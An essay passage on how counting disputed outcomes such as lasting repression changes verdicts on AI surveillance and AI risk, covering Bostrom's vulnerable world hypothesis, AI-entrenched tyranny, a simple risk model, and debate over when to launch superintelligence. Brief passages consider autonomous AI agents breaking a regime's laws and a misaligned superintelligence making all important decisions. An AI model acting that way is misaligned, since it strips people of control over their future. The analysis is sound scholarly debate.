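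Disclosure can undo an agreement, because people can sometimes agree on a policy only while nobody asks them why. Sen cites Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle on a decision without settling its exact grounds. Some councillors might support B because it catches criminals and others because it keeps out A. If the report required them to vote on the value of anonymity, they could lose that agreement.

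Still, Sen thinks that public decisions need more explicit reasons than private ones, partly so that officials can't push through a policy that people would reject if they understood it. The report can also reduce the drawbacks of being explicit by showing that B passes on both views, so the council doesn't have to choose between them. But it must not combine the views into one number without showing the numbers behind it.

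Governments still need to be more transparent. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "poor transparency of government business cases", the documents that justify public spending, among the problems the Treasury is addressing. Police may have good reasons to keep parts of a surveillance report secret, such as the location of cameras in an active investigation. But disclosing that the ruling party's wish to follow its rivals accounts for 15 of the benefits seems much less likely to help a criminal.

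## Do arguments about AI and human survival depend on how disputed uses are counted?

In the assessment of system A, the worst abuse would have cost $5 billion. Arguments about humanity's long-run survival involve much higher stakes. Closely monitoring everyone might be the only way to stop one person from killing a billion others, but it might also help a tyrant and his successors stay in power permanently. An assessor who counts only one of these possibilities can reach the opposite conclusion about AI's net risk from an assessor who counts both.

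### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments there could not keep the secret for long or confiscate all the glass, and somebody would start destroying cities.

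His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people keep inventing things, they may eventually draw a black ball.
2. The world is in what he calls a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
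3. In this condition, a black ball would almost certainly devastate civilisation. Bostrom sets the bar at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.
4. Restricting technology or changing people's motives would give only limited protection.
5. General protection therefore requires much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

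Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The fourth step may be the least obvious. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from them by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone. If a single attacker is enough, cutting the number of potential attackers from 1,000 to 500 hardly helps.

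He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Mass destruction becomes easy | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb | Preventive policing |
| 2a: Powerful states have a reason to cause destruction | Whichever side strikes first survives | Global governance |
| 2b: Many people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global warming several times worse than ours | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
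| 0: An invention has a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution, which may not be enough |

The last type is more plausible than it sounds. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked one of its reactions.

Surveillance mainly helps with Type 1. Bostrom suggests that it could even make Type 2a worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. An assessor who claims that AI surveillance reduces the danger of nuclear war would need a separate argument.

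Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing could involve. Everyone wears a tag around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that, at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He thinks it could save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes.

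The $140 cost of the system doesn't include what people lose when somebody watches them all day. Losing data privacy alone costs a person between $60 and $960 a year, judging by the answers Americans gave Winegar and Sunstein. That range runs from less than half the cost of the system to nearly seven times as much, and wearing a camera around the neck is much more intrusive than losing data privacy. The savings are also disputed, because a government that treats protest as a crime would count the protests it prevents as savings.

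Bostrom offers a reason for more surveillance but does not judge whether the world should have more of it. The strength of the reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. It supports the ability to stop acts that nearly everybody condemns, such as releasing a plague, but not the monitoring of people's opinions. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control private life, and make people afraid to say anything unusual.

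He also considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, since it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which somebody later uses the system to its full extent. But he thinks a careful project in calm times could also reduce the risk of tyranny, if it replaced a hasty project in a crisis.

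In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, even someone who has no objection to surveillance should expect less benefit from it.

### Could AI make tyranny permanent?

Tyrannies have so far ended. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states are vulnerable because a reformer may take over when a leader dies, and because their people can see freer and richer countries abroad. He feared that better surveillance would help keep reformers out, and that a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons could let a small group lock in its control.

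Small changes in stability matter a lot over long periods. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI reduced the yearly chance of falling to 0.1%, the regime would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might do this. Surveillance and accurate lie detection could expose disloyalty, and a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Human police officers can change their minds or refuse to shoot at their neighbours, and rulers have never been able to guarantee that they won't.

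*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI agents cannot feel loyal to a regime, so they may break its laws or undermine it. AI could also leave many citizens without work, which is dangerous for rulers who rely on economic growth to justify their power.

The two predictions depend partly on whether developers learn to control AI systems' goals. If they don't, a dictator can't trust his AI police any more than anyone else can. If they do, a major danger from AI becomes smaller, but an obedient AI police force becomes possible. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume both that dictators will be unable to control AI and that everyone else will be safe from it.

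Existing systems provide little evidence about permanence. The Chinese purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied appear to have reduced unrest, but only over a few years. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, from British police vans with facial recognition to a policing platform in Xinjiang. They found features that help authoritarian practices, such as weak oversight and many linked databases, in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

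Their Russian case shows how a system's purpose can change. Moscow introduced facial recognition on its metro as a convenient way to pay. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported arrests ahead of major holidays, when no protest had begun. In the United States, Flock Safety's number-plate cameras cover more than 6,000 cities, and nobody can easily shut the network down because so many separate owners run the cameras.

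These cases suggest that democracy alone does not rule out later abuse. But Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression and left those that prevent it for later work, so their study can't show how likely lasting repression is. They also found a case where safeguards seem to have worked. Amsterdam dropped an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud after audits found bias.

### A model of the net-risk verdict

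A simple model shows when the weight given to repression decides the verdict:

change in risk = a + w·t − e·m

- a is the new risk of extinction from AI itself.
- t is the added chance of lasting repression.
- w is how bad lasting repression is compared with extinction.
- m is the risk that people misuse dangerous technology to cause extinction.
- e is the share of that misuse risk that AI surveillance prevents.

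Suppose, with invented values, that a = 2%, t = 4%, m = 5% and e = 60%. Surveillance then prevents 3 percentage points of misuse risk, so the change in total risk is 2 + 4w − 3, or 4w − 1, which is positive when w is above 0.25. An assessor who counts only extinction sets w at 0 and finds that AI lowers total risk by 1 percentage point. An assessor who considers lasting repression as bad as extinction sets w at 1 and finds that AI raises total risk by 3 percentage points.

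An assessor may choose w unknowingly by choosing a definition of existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers inescapable dystopias as well as extinction, so anyone who adds up existential risks by this definition is in effect using w = 1. Someone who adds up only the chances of extinction is using w = 0, though both might report their answer as "the risk from AI".

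w can also fall outside this range. A person who thinks endless oppression is worse than no life would set it above 1. A supporter of the regime might set it below 0, because he counts permanent order as a benefit.

Assessors can also disagree about t because they classify the same outcome differently. Imagine a country in 2100 where everyone wears Bostrom's tag, crime is rare and elections still take place. One assessor calls this a safe democracy and leaves it out of t. Another includes it because she thinks no real opposition could organise when officials can hear every conversation. Even with the same forecast for 2100, they could enter very different probabilities of repression.

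The misuse risk also needs a weight if it includes disasters that humanity would survive, because it is inconsistent to count those in full while ignoring survivable tyranny. Bostrom deliberately set his threshold for devastation far below extinction. If all 5 points of misuse risk were disasters half as bad as extinction, preventing 60% of it would reduce the weighted risk by only 1.5 points. AI would then raise total risk by half a point even if repression were given no weight.

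The model gives a net result only if someone estimates every term. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe many ways in which AI could increase existential risk. They accept that it could also help people respond to danger, but say they do not aim to work out the net effect. A list of dangers like theirs can show that a and t are above zero, but not that they are larger than e·m.

### Searching for threats and little else

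The figures for e and t are linked because both depend on how much surveillance the system carries out. Suppose ten people separately try to release a deadly virus, and one success is enough for catastrophe. If police have a 60% chance of stopping each person, they have only a 0.6% chance of stopping all ten. Raising that to 60% would require a 95% chance of stopping each. A modest reduction in the total risk can therefore require very reliable policing, and a government that can reliably find every would-be attacker can probably also find every dissident.

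A more repressive system might also protect people less. Harsh monitoring may radicalise people and so increase the risk of misuse. If it makes citizens stop trusting the police, they may not report a neighbour who is buying suspicious equipment.

Bostrom suggests a design he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would receive only the information she needed, with names and other details removed where possible. In one version, AI would send an anonymous recording of suspicious behaviour to 100 random citizens. If at least ten thought it needed investigation, the authorities would get the full recording. Bostrom thinks cryptography might make such a system effective and hard to abuse, but leaves open whether anyone would achieve this in practice.

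Experience with simpler safeguards is discouraging. Sania and colleagues report that users of Flock's cameras must record why they are searching the data, but often write something too vague for an auditor to check. They also cite reports that Israeli analysts spent only 20 seconds checking each person an AI system had identified as a military target. Both safeguards depended on people who had a reason to ignore them. Bostrom's design is better because it would put some of the limits into the technology itself. But a government could still replace the software or appoint all of the supposedly independent parties.

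Another approach is to monitor dangerous equipment instead of people. Bostrom proposes that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so most laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could also check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories. These measures would reveal very little about anyone's politics. But they cover only the dangers people have thought of, and they would fail against a weapon made of something as common as glass.

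### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The benefits of AI discussed so far have been reductions in risk, but AI might also let people live much longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Some critics compare building it to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

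The paper takes a person-affecting stance, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves for later an analysis from an impersonal stance, which would also consider future generations who may or may not come into existence. He leaves out unusual considerations such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

His simplest model has two options, launching immediately or never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

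(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to nearly 99%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%, so the result depends mostly on the 1,400 years.

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting reduces the risk at launch, but some of the people alive today die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. His formula gives these results:

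| Wait | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 9 years | 32% | 80% | 774 |
| 22 years | 16% | 58% | 694 |
| 50 years | 4% | 29% | 414 |

People alive today do best by waiting about 9 years, which still leaves nearly a one-in-three chance that everybody dies. Waiting 22 years would halve that risk but shorten their life expectancy by about a tenth. Someone who wants humanity to continue might gladly accept that loss, but the calculation doesn't count humanity's continuation as a benefit.

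Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually favours a longer wait, though it can favour a shorter one if life after the launch is much better. Dislike of gambling with one's life also favours waiting. In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety improves fastest just after researchers have built a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the system itself. The best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

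The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to favour an earlier launch. What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that living much beyond 70 adds little value, favours a later launch. He rejects this view because people's reluctance to live longer may come from the pain and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. This seems a fair answer to someone who dreads illness, but is less convincing for someone who thinks a life should have an end.

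### What the calculation leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. He cares about future generations, for example, and Bostrom's calculation doesn't include that concern.

One can add a place for it. Suppose a woman values humanity's long-term survival as much as F extra years of her own life. If humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence, and would also survive a successful launch, the condition becomes:

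(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F

If F is 0, she accepts a risk of up to 97%. With the same forecasts, the limit falls to 49% if F is 1,400 and to about 10% if F is 12,600. Bostrom could fairly reply that humanity isn't certain to survive without superintelligence. If its chance were only 80%, the limit in the last case would rise substantially, from about 10% to 28%, but would still be far below 97%.

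Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want advanced AI launched later for her grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want it launched earlier to save their parents. This is plausible for relatives who are already alive, but not for the grandchildren a couple hopes to have in 2060, because nobody has a matching wish for an earlier launch.

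Some people also want to go on living in a world they understand. An analyst might account for this by assigning a lower quality to life after superintelligence. But even if each of those years counts as only half as good as a year now, the acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 94%, because there are 1,400 of them. This method treats a wish about what kind of world should exist as a small discount on a very long life, so it leaves out the view that a world people don't understand would be a loss for humanity, however long any one person lives in it.

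The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a 50% chance of bringing 1,400 good years, and a 30% chance of bringing 1,400 years under permanent tyranny. If years under tyranny count as zero, the launch is worth 700 good years, far more than 40. If each of them is bad enough to cancel two good years, the launch is worth −140, so the weight given to repression can reverse this calculation too.

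Counting only deaths also affects the conclusion. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could rationally tolerate an even higher chance of such goals than of extinction. A world where humans survive comfortably but an AI makes all the important decisions would count as a success in his life-expectancy calculation. By Ord's definition, it could be an existential catastrophe if humanity had permanently lost most of its potential.

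### The debate over the 97%

One critic pointed out online that, in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Almost nobody would accept the certain deaths, yet that option seems better than the gamble in one respect, because the survivors could have descendants.

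Bostrom replied that the model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the given assumptions, and "is not meant to show" that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people selected by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers are the same, and that the lottery leaves people with very unequal outcomes.

These are good replies to the charge that Bostrom endorses mass killing, but they also show how much the life-expectancy calculation omits. If it matters whether someone kills people or allows technology to advance, it may also matter whether a patient chooses surgery or a company operates on everybody. Häggström makes a similar point, and finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He accepts that asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population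 should consent before anybody launches superintelligence.

A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, because the minority would face the same risk of death without having agreed to it. It would at least test Häggström's guess that most people would turn down the chance to live to 1,000 if it meant accepting even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He gives no survey evidence for this, and a terminally ill patient might accept the risk.

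Häggström also objects to the paper's emphasis. Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view, but policymakers may remember the surgery analogy without its assumptions. The paper warns that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the online discussion, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a better view or one group in a moral parliament. He also argued that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

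That is true, but people who care less about future people can still care whether there are any. Studying one moral view at a time is sensible, as long as readers don't treat one part of the answer as the whole. To use Bostrom's result in a decision, an assessor would have to combine it with the impersonal analysis he left out, and how they combined the two could affect the decision more than any number in his tables.

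Critics also asked why he didn't put more weight on other ways to extend life, such as medical research without superintelligence. He agreed that progress there would make a longer wait better for people alive today. In the paper's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with fewer deaths than 10 years of waiting would cause now.

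### Which conclusions survive?

Some arguments about AI and human survival do not depend on w, the weight given to repression. In the risk model, if a is greater than e·m, AI raises total risk as counted by anyone who thinks repression is bad or neutral. If a + t is less than e·m, AI lowers total risk as counted by anyone who thinks repression is no worse than extinction. The result depends on w only when neither condition holds, so better forecasts could sometimes make the moral disagreement irrelevant.

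Comparisons between ways of using AI can also survive when the overall verdict doesn't. Suppose a = 2% and m = 5% as before, but governments can choose how much to monitor. With invented figures, the change in total risk in percentage points is:

| Use of AI | t | e | If w = 0 | If w = 0.25 | If w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0% | 0% | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Checks on laboratories and DNA orders | 0.2% | 30% | +0.5 | +0.55 | +0.7 |
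| Restricted searches for threats | 1% | 50% | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Universal monitoring | 4% | 60% | −1 | 0 | +3 |

Universal monitoring is the best option for someone who counts only extinction and the worst for someone who considers repression as bad as extinction. Both can agree that laboratory checks and restricted searches are better than no monitoring, provided they also agree that the safeguards work, because at w = 1 a restricted search with t = 4% would be worse than no monitoring.

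Bostrom's claim that the world is not safe without superintelligence also holds whatever one thinks of future generations, because people die and other dangers exist. But his case for launching at a 32% risk depends on counting only the people alive today and on giving their extra years enough weight.

His advice to pause just before launch is more robust than his advice to get there quickly. If safety improves fastest once researchers have the finished system, a pause at that point helps both people who want to live longer and people who want humanity to continue. Getting there quickly mainly helps those who would otherwise die before then. Someone who cares more about future generations would usually prefer to arrive later and more safely, unless the delay exposed humanity to other serious risks.

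A pause in AI development can itself involve a contested good, depending on who enforces it. Bostrom lists the growth of a powerful control apparatus among the ways a pause could backfire, and warns that enforcing a global ban might eventually lead towards totalitarianism. A company that uses its lead to do more testing needs no such apparatus, but it can pause only until its competitors catch up. A global ban could last longer, but governments might have to inspect data centres everywhere. People who disagree about surveillance may therefore agree that a pause would make AI safer but disagree about whether to enforce one.
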